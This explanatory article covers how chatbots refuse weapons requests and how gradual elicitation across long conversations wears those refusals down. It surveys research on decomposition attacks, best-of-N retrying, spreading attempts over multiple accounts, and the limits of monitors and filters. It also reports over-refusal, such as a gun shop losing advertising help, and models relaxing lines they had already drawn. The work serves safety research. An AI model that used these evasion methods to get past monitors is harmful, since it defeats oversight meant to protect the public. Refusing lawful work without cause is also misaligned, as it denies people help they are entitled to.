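# Stopping Chatbots from Helping People Make Weapons: Refusals That Hold Over Long Conversations

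## How chatbots refuse weapon requests, and what gradual elicitation means

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to write replies one word at a time. These models can explain how most things work, including things people could use to hurt others, so the companies train them to decline some requests. Declining a request is called a refusal, and a standard example is declining to give step-by-step help with making weapons.

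OpenAI has admitted that its safety features are more reliable in short conversations and may weaken in long ones, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Someone who is refused after asking a blunt question may therefore get much of the answer later, after an hour of friendly conversation.

Much of the current worry concerns 3D-printed guns, which are made partly or mostly on a machine that builds solid objects from digital files. Files for a complete gun have circulated since May 2013, when the American company Defense Distributed posted a design online. The US State Department ordered the company to take it down, but copies kept circulating. Printing a gun is lawful in some places and a crime in others. US federal law lets people make a gun for their own use, within limits, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Second Amendment protects the practice.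 About a third of the states nonetheless ban or regulate home-made guns (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, Associated Press). The United Kingdom bans making any gun without government approval, and Singapore punishes people for possessing even a blueprint without a licence. Home-made guns without serial numbers are called ghost guns because police cannot trace them through sales records.

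### What makes a chatbot refuse

A newly built language model continues whatever text it is given, such as the first page of a manual, and has no tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it on example conversations that contain the sort of reply they want, including refusals. Each example adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar replies more probable. In the next stage, preference training, the model writes several replies to the same message, people or another model score them, and training shifts the parameters toward the replies that scored well. If a polite refusal outscores a bomb recipe often enough, the model will learn to refuse requests for bomb recipes, including requests worded in ways that did not appear in training.

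This produces only a tendency to refuse, though often a very strong one. The model chooses each word based on the whole conversation so far, so it can refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another.

Companies write rules to decide which replies deserve high scores. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) barred "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people, and asked for neutral facts where information has both harmful and legitimate uses. One example has a user asking for the steps to build a bomb. In the approved reply, the chatbot declines, gives the reason in a sentence, and offers to talk about how engineers approach a similar problem in harmless fields.

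OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the edition published on 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. Written rules describe what a company is aiming for, and OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

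Because training can fail, the companies also use monitors, or classifiers, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that score messages or replies and can block them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several versions of Claude running at once as monitors, each looking for one type of violation. When a monitor flags something, Anthropic can add instructions to the hidden text that steers Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from replying at all. OpenAI runs automated checks on what users type, what ChatGPT writes back and what users upload. The usual consequence, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, is a warning or a blocked reply. Anthropic's monitors have to process trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) without costing much or bothering honest users, so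 it is tempting to have each monitor read as little as possible.

When OpenAI's systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the flag or ban the user, and a ban may extend to the same person's other accounts. The user can appeal. If staff see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Account-level enforcement means reviewing, restricting or banning a user because of behaviour across several conversations, and OpenAI has been adding to it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

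Nearly all of this depends on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the company can't monitor conversations or ban accounts. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but users can remove them.

### One blunt request

Suppose a man opens a new chat and, in his first message, asks for complete instructions for making an untraceable gun at home.

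An input monitor may check his message before the chatbot writes anything. This kind of message is about the easiest to catch, because it states both the object and the purpose in one sentence. The company can block the message, warn him, or let it through with added instructions that make the model more careful.

If the message does go through, the model will very probably refuse because of its training. It may refuse flatly, or it may give a safe completion, a reply that supplies the harmless part of an answer and leaves out the dangerous detail. For example, it might explain the law where he lives or why police worry about such guns. If the model slips and starts giving the instructions, an output monitor that reads the reply can cut it off before he has much to work with.

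If that monitor also misses the exchange, the man gets his answer, and the remaining layer can only deal with him afterwards. A reviewer may read the exchange the next day and close his account, or refer him to the police if the rest of the conversation warrants it. That can greatly affect what he does next, but he will already have the reply.

Stacking the layers helps because their error rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input monitor misses one blunt request in ten, the model answers one in twenty of those that reach it, and the output monitor misses one bad reply in ten. Then one blunt request in 2,000 succeeds, although no layer is especially good. Anthropic relies on this layering in Claude's constitution, which tells the model that it need not act as the last line of defence because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude have their own safeguards.

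The multiplication holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. If whatever gets a request past the input monitor also gets it past the model and the output monitor, three layers protect little better than one. A blunt request comes reasonably close to meeting this condition. Its danger is obvious at every stage, so a miss is mostly chance, and all three layers seldom miss the same request.

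### The same help, a little at a time

Gradual elicitation means using many turns to get help that a chatbot would refuse if the user asked for it directly. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply.

Gradual elicitation means using a series of ordinary questions to get information that a chatbot would refuse to give if asked for it directly. A locksmith, for example, would turn away a stranger who asked how to get into the house across the road while its owners were on holiday. But if the stranger said he was restoring an old house, the locksmith might explain how locks have changed and why some are weaker than others, because customers ask such questions all the time. By the end of the afternoon, the stranger could know enough to get into the house, though the locksmith could not point to any one answer he should have withheld.

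The locksmith compared each question with the one before it, found the step small, and never added up the steps. He also stopped thinking of the man as a stranger. By four o'clock he rather liked him, and he had no way to check the explanations the man gave for everything.

A chatbot is in a worse position than a locksmith in some respects. A locksmith can recognise a returning customer, but a chatbot user can open a new chat, and the chatbot has no record of the old one unless the company carries something over. A chatbot also talks to a vast number of people at once, so a weakness that one of them finds is there for all the others. Its one advantage, in principle, is that it need not forget, because the full text of the conversation is available to the model and to any monitor the company runs. A monitor that scores only the latest message loses this advantage.

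Gradual elicitation also makes stacked safeguards less effective than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest, because their errors are no longer independent. If each message in a conversation looks harmless, the input monitor, the model and the output monitor will all pass it for the same reason.

The definition of gradual elicitation does not depend on the user's intent. A curious person asking follow-up questions may drift, without planning to, into requests that the chatbot would have refused at the outset. Gradual elicitation has occurred if the chatbot ends up giving help that it would have withheld in the first turn. A safety tester can check this by comparing that help with the chatbot's response to the same request at the start of a new conversation.

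Companies have published more about a related problem, in which warning signs appear well before the request. In an example from Claude's constitution, Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if he says he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he claims he was joking. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry these signs into later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately hard cases, safe responses in harm-to-others scenarios improved by 16% within long single conversations, and by 52% across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default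 model. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model still failed.

These gains apply only partly to gradual elicitation, because the method needs a warning sign somewhere in the record, and a conversation that stays technical and polite may not contain one. OpenAI has so far limited the work to self-harm and harm to others, though it may extend it to biology and cybersecurity. Privacy is also a reason to limit how much context a model uses. The October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on considering context carefully. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the section says that the model should use context and memory proportionately and respect the user's privacy and control.

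### Why guns are harder to police than nerve agents

Gradual elicitation would be a much smaller problem if everything to do with guns were off limits, because the chatbot could refuse the first question. Companies come close to this for some weapons. OpenAI's 2025 rules excluded any steps toward creating, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's ban on helping with bioweapons is a hard constraint that no instruction can lift.

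A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent blocks very few legitimate requests, because almost nobody outside a few specialist laboratories has an honest use for the steps, and the people in those laboratories do not need a chatbot. But many people have honest questions about guns. A hunter may want to know why his rifle keeps jamming, a gunsmith may need help with a repair, a novelist may want a scene to be realistic, a collector may be trying to date a pistol he inherited, and a police officer may need to identify an odd plastic object found in the boot of a car. Their questions overlap with those of somebody planning a shooting, sometimes word for word. Engineers call this kind of information dual-use.

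Anthropic advises Claude in such cases to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them, as if setting a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the help. Claude can help with others even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

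A rough inequality captures the reasoning. Let p be the share of users who would misuse the answer, b the average benefit to an honest user, and h the harm that a successful misuse would do. Let u stand for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the chatbot's help than with the other sources open to them; here it is the added chance that the misuse succeeds. Answering does more good than refusing when

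(1 − p) × b > p × u × h

For a request about a nerve agent, the benefit b is about zero and the harm h may be thousands of lives, so the inequality fails even if the probability p is tiny. Most questions about guns have a real benefit, and the uplift u is small because the answers are in any decent library. The harm is also far lower, since a shooting, though terrible, kills far fewer people than a chemical attack on a city. Many gun questions therefore pass easily, a few clearly fail, and the rest depend on numbers that nobody knows.

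The wording of a request affects whether a chatbot should answer it. Anthropic thinks Claude can probably tell people which household chemicals not to combine, since most people who ask are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home. Users can also break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Each answer gives almost no help by itself, so the chatbot gives each one. Anthropic suggests that it can help to imagine 1,000 users and choose the best policy for responding to all of them, and this can work provided that the chatbot imagines each user sending the entire conversation, not just its last message.

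The law gives chatbots limited guidance on which weapon requests to refuse. A rule against helping with illegal activities gives different results in London and in parts of the United States, and a chatbot often cannot reliably tell where its user is or whether he is the gunsmith he claims to be. Anthropic lets businesses supply some of this context. For instance, a retailer of firearm-cleaning equipment can turn on detailed product explanations that Claude would not give by default.

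Rules that are too strict cause over-refusal, which is declining a request that is lawful and harmless. Williams reports in *ChatGPT launches new anti-gun AI policies* that an Ohio gun shop that had long used ChatGPT for its advertising found in October 2026 that the chatbot would no longer help. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that OpenAI has decided to accept over-refusal for teenagers, and will restrict practical weapons information even when their questions appear harmless.

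Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty with 3D printers. In September 2026, California passed a law that may eventually require the printers to screen files and block guns, though its main requirement is not yet in effect (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026). Software that looks for gun parts could also block harmless print jobs, because many tubes, brackets and levers look similar, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*. Film prop makers were among those who objected to the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026).

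OpenAI has trained its chatbots to focus less on who is asking and more on what a reply would enable somebody to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method. During training, the model loses points for an unsafe reply in proportion to how dangerous it is, and gains points for being useful, even indirectly. It no longer has to make a yes-or-no decision by guessing at the user's motives. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the older o3 on dual-use requests and considerably more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. This approach is useful for gun requests because a gunsmith and someone posing as one get much the same reply, so a false story helps less.

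Judging the reply instead of the user has limits. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of requests in which the task stays the same but the apparent intent varies, so that the right response ranges from full help through limited help to refusal. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task. Some changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, and some gave abstract answers that were still unsafe. Long conversations also remain difficult, because a reply can be safe by itself but follow twenty-nine similar ones, and whoever scores it has to decide whether those count.

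## Theory: why judging each message alone is not enough

Scoring the thirtieth reply without reading the first twenty-nine loses evidence about the user. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives an idea of how much that evidence can matter.

### Small signs of intent add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 means harm, and that a certain kind of message is five times as likely to come from such a user as from an honest one. The odds that a given user means harm start at 1 to 9,999, and each message of this kind multiplies them by five. After one message they are 5 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.05%. A company could hardly refuse people on that basis, because about 1,999 of every 2,000 people it refused would be honest. After six messages the odds have grown by a factor of 5^6, or 15,625, and the probability is about 61%.

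A monitor that scored each message separately would score each of the six at 0.05% and let them all through. A conversation-level monitor, which scores the whole exchange so far, could reach 61%. In principle, it can always do at least as well as a single-message monitor, because it could ignore everything but the latest message.

But the 61% is very sensitive to the estimated strength of each clue, because a modest error compounds over six messages. If each message is only three times as likely to come from a harmful user, the probability after six falls to about 7%, and if it is only twice as likely, to 0.6%.

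The multiplication also requires the messages to be independent evidence. Among honest users, sending one such message must not make another more likely, and the same must hold among harmful users. Questions about guns violate this condition, since an honest user who asks one usually asks several because he hunts or is writing a thriller.

Suppose that one honest user in a hundred is an enthusiast who sends these messages as often as a harmful user does, while the other ninety-nine send them a fifth as often. A single message is still 4.8 times more likely to come from a harmful user, so a test on single messages would hardly reveal that the enthusiasts exist. But six messages now raise the probability of harm to only about 1%, and sixty would raise it no further. By then the monitor has ruled out nearly everyone except the harmful users and the enthusiasts, who send the same messages and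 outnumber them by about a hundred to one.

Real conversations show this kind of clustering. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for signs of psychological risk in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. A sign that appeared in one reply tended to recur in the next, and different signs tended to appear together. The study covered chatbot replies rather than users' questions, but adding up flags as if they were separate pieces of evidence causes the same problem with both.

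One fix is to give each clue less than its full weight. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) describes a system that questions automated accounts on a social network to work out their intent. It treats the answers as independent, although they come from one conversation, and then adjusts their influence with a weight, β. It flags an account once the probability of bad intent reaches one half. In the example of the six messages, a β of one half would multiply the odds by 125 instead of 15,625 and leave the probability at 1.2%, far below the threshold. The same user is well over the threshold at full weight, so β matters a great deal, and the company has to estimate it from data about real users.

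No choice of weights helps if honest and harmful users produce the same record. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives a short proof. A monitor's alarm depends only on its observations, so if harmful and harmless runs produce the same observations with the same probabilities, the alarm will go off equally often on both. Catching 90% of the harmful users would then mean flagging 90% of the honest users who resemble them. Storing more of the same transcript doesn't help, because telling the two groups apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as a threat the user made in an earlier chat.

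Some evidence suggests that harmful conversations look different from early on. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented each conversation as a path through a numerical map of meanings and used the path to predict whether an attack was under way. Their classifiers were nearly perfect, but largely because they could count the turns. The shape of the path still predicted the outcome better than chance from the first few turns alone. But when only one user in 10,000 means harm, a classifier has to do much better than chance to be useful.

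### Harmless parts, dangerous whole

The argument from composition would hold even if a company could judge every single reply perfectly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the point for software agents, and the proof carries over to pieces of information. Suppose two treasure maps are each torn in half, and only matching halves lead to treasure. The left half of either map is harmless with the right half of the other, so a rule that permits every harmless combination has to permit all four halves. That lets a matching pair through, but forbidding any one half would block a harmless combination. No list of permitted pieces can therefore allow every harmless combination and block every matching pair.

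The difficulty arises only when the danger needs several ingredients at once. If each dangerous capability followed from a single ingredient, a company could withhold that ingredient. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes the smallest possible case, with three capabilities, where reaching the third requires both of the others. If two agents each have a different one of the required capabilities, they can reach the third together, though neither could alone.

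*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to chatbots. It describes a forbidden text as a set of permitted pieces plus a structure for combining them. Its example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays but is built from ordinary functions. A filter on replies can check each piece but not the structure, which may exist only in the user's head. The filter also can't ban every component of forbidden texts, because the smallest components are letters, which all texts use.

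Glukhov and his co-authors acknowledge that the alphabet example also shows the weakness in the argument. A user who can arrange letters into a forbidden text must already know the text, so the chatbot has told him nothing new. How much a real user gains depends on how much of the structure he has to supply himself. They say people would have to assess this case by case.

A later paper measures the gain. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, score the danger of a set of answers by how much surer they make the user of something he should not learn. Let p be his confidence in the correct forbidden answer before the conversation and q his confidence afterwards. The leakage is

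q × log(q / p)

If his confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2 (with natural logarithms). Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold rise, but the leakage is only 0.02. This makes sense because he would still almost certainly be wrong.

Now suppose a safeguard guarantees that no single answer leaks more than a small amount ε. The paper proves that k answers, given in separate conversations, leak at most

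k × ε + D

where D reflects how far the answers depend on one another. D is zero in some simple cases, but it may be positive when pieces are worth more together than apart, like the halves of the maps. The bound is a ceiling, so it does not prove that any real user could collect that much. It does mean that a guarantee about each answer becomes weaker with every further answer.

The company can make ε smaller, but that makes the chatbot less useful to honest users. The simplest safeguard that meets the guarantee gives the chatbot's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any one answer could leak. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 unit and the company will tolerate half a unit in total. If it expects one question, it can set ε to 0.5, and t is 50%. If it wants to allow for twenty questions and D is zero, ε has to fall to 0.025, and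 people get a real answer one time in forty. The paper proves that usefulness to honest users falls to the same fraction, t, wherever the company applies the safeguard.

No company would run a chatbot that way, and cleverer safeguards could waste less. But the paper gives a limit that applies to every safeguard with the same guarantee. An honest user can learn much more than ε from an answer only if he wants to know something different from what the harmful user wants to know, or if the answer makes the harmful user more confident of something harmless. The company can therefore tell a hunter the law on transporting a rifle without revealing much that would help a harmful user. It can tell far less to a gunsmith who wants to know exactly what someone planning to make an untraceable gun wants to know.

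Privacy researchers faced a similar problem. They once assumed that deleting names from a dataset would hide the people in it, but found that a few harmless attributes could identify someone when combined. They then developed differential privacy, which adds noise to released results to limit how much they can reveal about any one person. Glukhov and his co-authors hope for the same kind of change in AI safety, from asking whether an answer is forbidden to asking how much the answers have revealed together.

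The k × ε bound, however, describes a safeguard with no memory. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that a defender with a memory can sometimes escape the trade-off. The defender uses a "watchman", a program that keeps a small running summary of the conversation. The summary must always differ between a history where answering could lead to harm and one where it could not. Refusals must not themselves complete the harm, and at each safe point there must be one answer that is useful to every honest user whose history has the same summary. If these conditions hold, the defender can refuse only at the dangerous points, never fail, and still be helpful.

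These conditions are hard to meet. The same work shows that the deciding clue may lie arbitrarily far back, so a monitor that reads only the last few messages can miss it. A summary that restarts with each new chat will lose the pieces from earlier chats. *Pandora's Toolbox* grants that a monitor with access to every context would deal with scattered pieces, but notes that the contexts may belong to different parties. If a user asked two chatbot companies half the questions each, the companies would have to pool their customers' conversations to catch it, and most customers would presumably object.

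A user who splits a dangerous question across several messages still has to put the answers together and check that the result is right. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how hard this is. It used fifty multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that safety-trained models refused and a small open-weight model usually got wrong. When asked outright, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got only 1.3% right. When the small model broke the questions up and assembled GPT-5's replies, the score rose to between 45% and 51%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

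So a cheap program can do some of the assembly that the reply leaves to the user. But the assembly here ended in choosing one of four options, while someone making a physical object has to get every step right without an answer key. The reply is therefore probably stronger for weapons than these scores suggest.

Brown and colleagues also measured how well a monitor could recognise the broken-up questions one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard monitor scored 0.60. When a larger monitor could also read the user's most suspicious earlier messages, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, though false alarms remained frequent.

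### What no filter can decide

Glukhov, Shumailov and their co-authors have two further results about filters. One relies on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour falls in a given class. Therefore no filter, whether it reads the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both, can judge every program correctly.

The other result is more extreme, but it applies only to filters that see just the replies. It assumes that the chatbot can put its answer into any reversible code the user chooses, and that the filter must treat a coded answer the same as the original. Any innocent-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

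The all-or-nothing result depends heavily on its assumptions. The 2023 paper concedes that chatbots make mistakes when they apply complicated codes. It also concedes that the result does not cover a filter that reads the user's messages along with the replies, and so could notice the request for a code.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also deals with filters on users' messages. It proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, some models cannot be protected by any filter that runs much faster than they do. A time-lock puzzle is a message that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computing. A model that runs for longer than its filter can open a puzzle that the filter cannot, and the filter cannot distinguish a harmful puzzle from an innocent message.

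Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real thefts. They are right that companies prefer monitors that use much less compute than the model. But gradual elicitation mostly happens in plain language, and a page of plain instructions for making a gun is easy to recognize as harmful. Their result about replies covers cases where harm is hard to judge, and they say that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to see.

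*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) separates forbidden texts from forbidden actions. If a company can list the harmful actions, and a monitor sees every action and can stop it, the monitor can work with no misses or false alarms. There is no such guarantee for text, because the monitor has to decide whether the text is harmful before delivering it, and for some definitions of harmful no procedure can do that. A monitor can watch an AI agent send emails or move money, but a chatbot that explains things delivers only text, and any gun-making happens later, where the company cannot see it. California's law on 3D printers would move the check closer to the act, though software that screens print files would still have to judge a file rather than an action.

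These proofs rule out a perfect filter, but they don't establish how often a decent one fails. A filter that fails occasionally is well worth having unless users can keep trying.

### Trying again

Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of attempts, and a user makes fifty attempts that succeed or fail independently. The chance that the safeguard holds every time is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that it fails at least once is

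1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

To bring the risk over fifty attempts back down to 2%, the company would need a safeguard that fails only about once in 2,500.

This argument depends on each attempt having the same 2% chance of success, whatever the request. A safeguard that fails half the time on 4% of requests and never on the rest also has an average failure rate of 2%. But fifty attempts at each request would break it on only about 4% of them, because repetition never works on the other 96%.

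Real models fall between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models and collected 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. Repetition made harmful answers much more likely, but 82% of the requests to Olmo never produced one. If every request had had a 0.3% chance on each try, nearly all of them would have produced a harmful answer within 10,000 tries. These models also ran without the monitors that companies put around their commercial chatbots.

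The mathematics of this is fairly well understood. For a single request, the chance that the safeguard is still holding shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many requests, it can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because the requests that are hardest to break come to dominate the average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives this for models that make repeated attempts at problems. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to safeguards. They let the chance of failure vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The attack success rate, here the share of requests on which at least one try has got past the safeguard, is then roughly

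1 − C × N^(−α)

after N tries at each request, where C and α are constants that a tester can estimate from a modest number of tries. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for a simpler baseline. If the average failure rate is 2% and α is 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, their formula (with its correction for small N) gives about 40% after fifty tries, instead of 64%.

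A test that allows only one try per request can mislead people choosing between safeguards by ranking them in the wrong order. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 1.6% on a single try but were ten percentage points apart after repeated tries.

A user who retries also has to recognise a good answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that sent each of fifty harmful requests to a model 100 times. An automatic check for refusal phrases counted a success on every request. Manual inspection put the success rate at about 42%, and some of the apparent successes were gibberish that happened to contain words from the request. A researcher can discard gibberish, but a mistake in a plausible answer is harder to spot, especially for the people who most need a chatbot's help.

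Retrying also takes time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that developers compare the effort needed to get past their safeguards with the effort that would-be attackers are willing to make. They would estimate the risk with and without the safeguarded chatbot and take the difference. If the safeguards fail 2% of the time, a user needs fifty tries on average, or about four hours at five minutes each. If they fail once in 2,500 tries, he needs more than 200 hours, and many people would give up or look elsewhere. Instructions for home-made guns are fairly easy to find elsewhere, which lowers the chatbot's uplift but also means that its safeguards prevent less.

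Perhaps the strongest reply is that a company can keep a record of every attempt its safeguard blocks. If it cuts a user off after three blocked attempts, his chance of success drops from 64% to about 6%. This would also cut off some honest people, including lawful gun owners who reworded a question after the chatbot refused it by mistake.

Gradual elicitation is harder to catch by counting blocked attempts. A user who asks fifty questions that each look harmless may never trigger a refusal, so the company must rely on weak evidence.

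A record of one account also misses what the same user does on other accounts. A user limited to three attempts per account would need seventeen accounts to make fifty. Brown and colleagues point out that opening them takes time and money, may require new payment details, and can itself look suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that links activity across accounts, on simulated cyberattacks hidden in a large volume of harmless traffic. The monitor caught 65.8% of the misuse and missed about a third, while the best monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate of 1.47%.

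Linking works less well when several people, or one person with several identities, collect answers separately and combine them elsewhere. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the company cannot see the answers being combined, so a coordinated group may look just like several unrelated customers. Stronger identity checks would reduce this problem, but some lawful users would lose access and the rest would lose some privacy.

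## Experiments on training models to keep refusing in long conversations

Monitors and account checks have less to catch when the model refuses reliably. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to keep refusing however the user later reframes the request. Their best methods make models much harder to persuade over several turns, but also make them refuse many more harmless requests.

### How much refusal weakens

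In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared direct requests with scripted conversations of several turns, using two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In both tests, they instructed the models to weigh the user's intent before replying. They put about a hundred harmful requests to each model directly, twelve times each, while varying how randomly it chose its words. At most 9% of the requests got a harmful answer even once. When they worked requests from the same collection into the conversations, the models gave a harmful final reply in 31% to 43% of them, even though each conversation ran only once. Without the instructions, the models failed in about half the conversations.

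Ma and colleagues then widened the test to five sets of conversations, 3,738 in all. With no added defence, Llama's final reply was safe 59.9% of the time on average and Qwen's 46.1%. On the hardest set, which human testers had written, the figures were 38.0% and 22.3%.

These numbers depend a good deal on which model judges the replies. GPT-5-mini decided which replies were safe. When five other automatic judges marked the same replies, they put Llama's score on the human-written set between 47% and 60%, and Qwen's between 38% and 53%. Every judge found a serious weakness, but the differences between their scores were larger than the improvement from some defences.

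Commercial models are much more robust, though they also do worse in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for the model without its usual monitors. On single messages that might lead to self-harm, the model replied safely 99.3% of the time. When another Claude model played a user with a persona and a goal over many turns, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of conversations (±14 points). For child safety, the rate fell from 99.9% on single messages to 84% over many turns. Adding the system prompt, the hidden instructions that steer the model on Anthropic's own website, raised the long-conversation scores to 94% for self-harm and 100% for child safety.

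Part of this drop occurs because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If a model behaved well on 99.3% of turns, independently, it would get through ten turns without a lapse about 93% of the time, which is well short of explaining 60%. Some of the rest may come from stricter marking, since one bad reply fails the whole conversation, and from the deliberate difficulty of the test conversations.

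Results for weapons may differ from those for self-harm. Anthropic uses a different marking scheme for each risk area and warns against comparing scores between them. It found that, without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled long conversations about biological weapons worse than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and that the system prompt helped close the gap. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the card for the next release, Mowshowitz noticed that some harmlessness scores had slipped further. He wasn't worried, and suspected that the model was often right and the marking scheme wrong.

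OpenAI has published less on this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges, but gives no figures. The simulated long conversations that OpenAI introduced before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not weapons.

### Why it weakens

Safety training makes a refusal the most likely response to a single blunt request, but after fifteen helpful answers, a sixteenth fits the pattern of the conversation better. The earlier answers serve as examples for the next one because nothing in the transcript marks any of them as a mistake.

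Preference training probably makes refusals less likely to hold in long conversations. People who score replies tend to like agreeable ones, so training makes models agreeable in general, and a user who has been friendly for an hour has given the model plenty to agree with. Safety training also seems to have relied mostly on short exchanges with the harmful request in the first message. A model trained that way has had little practice refusing in the middle of a pleasant conversation.

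These explanations overlap and are hard to test separately. Anthropic's reviewers saw behavior in Fable 5.1 that is at least consistent with them. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". It was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to accept a framing that made a harmful request sound legitimate, such as an academic exercise.

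Researchers have better evidence for a mechanism inside the reply itself. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma models with the versions that existed before safety training. One can make such a comparison word by word. If the trained model gives each possible next token the probability p, and the original gives it q, the difference between them at that point is

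Σ p × log(p / q)

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Qi and colleagues found that the difference was large for the first few tokens of a reply and small afterwards. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with a refusal. Once a reply had begun by complying, the trained model carried on much as the original would have.

The models in this work are old, and later training reaches deeper into the reply. As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples where a harmful reply has already begun and the model breaks off. Two years later, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested preference training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies, staged training lowered the probability of the text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, on average across three models.

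The finding still matters for long conversations. Ma and colleagues argue that a user doesn't need to tamper with the opening of the reply, because he can gradually steer the conversation until a compliant opening is the natural one. By the time he asks for the dangerous part, the model no longer refuses, even though it hasn't yet written anything harmful.

The model's internal activity may still reflect the danger. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then examined the model's internal activity at that point. The activity separated harmful from harmless replies much more clearly there than at ordinary words, and the separation grew as the reply went on. So the information was available well into the reply, but the model normally made little use of it when choosing the next word.

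### Retraining on whole conversations

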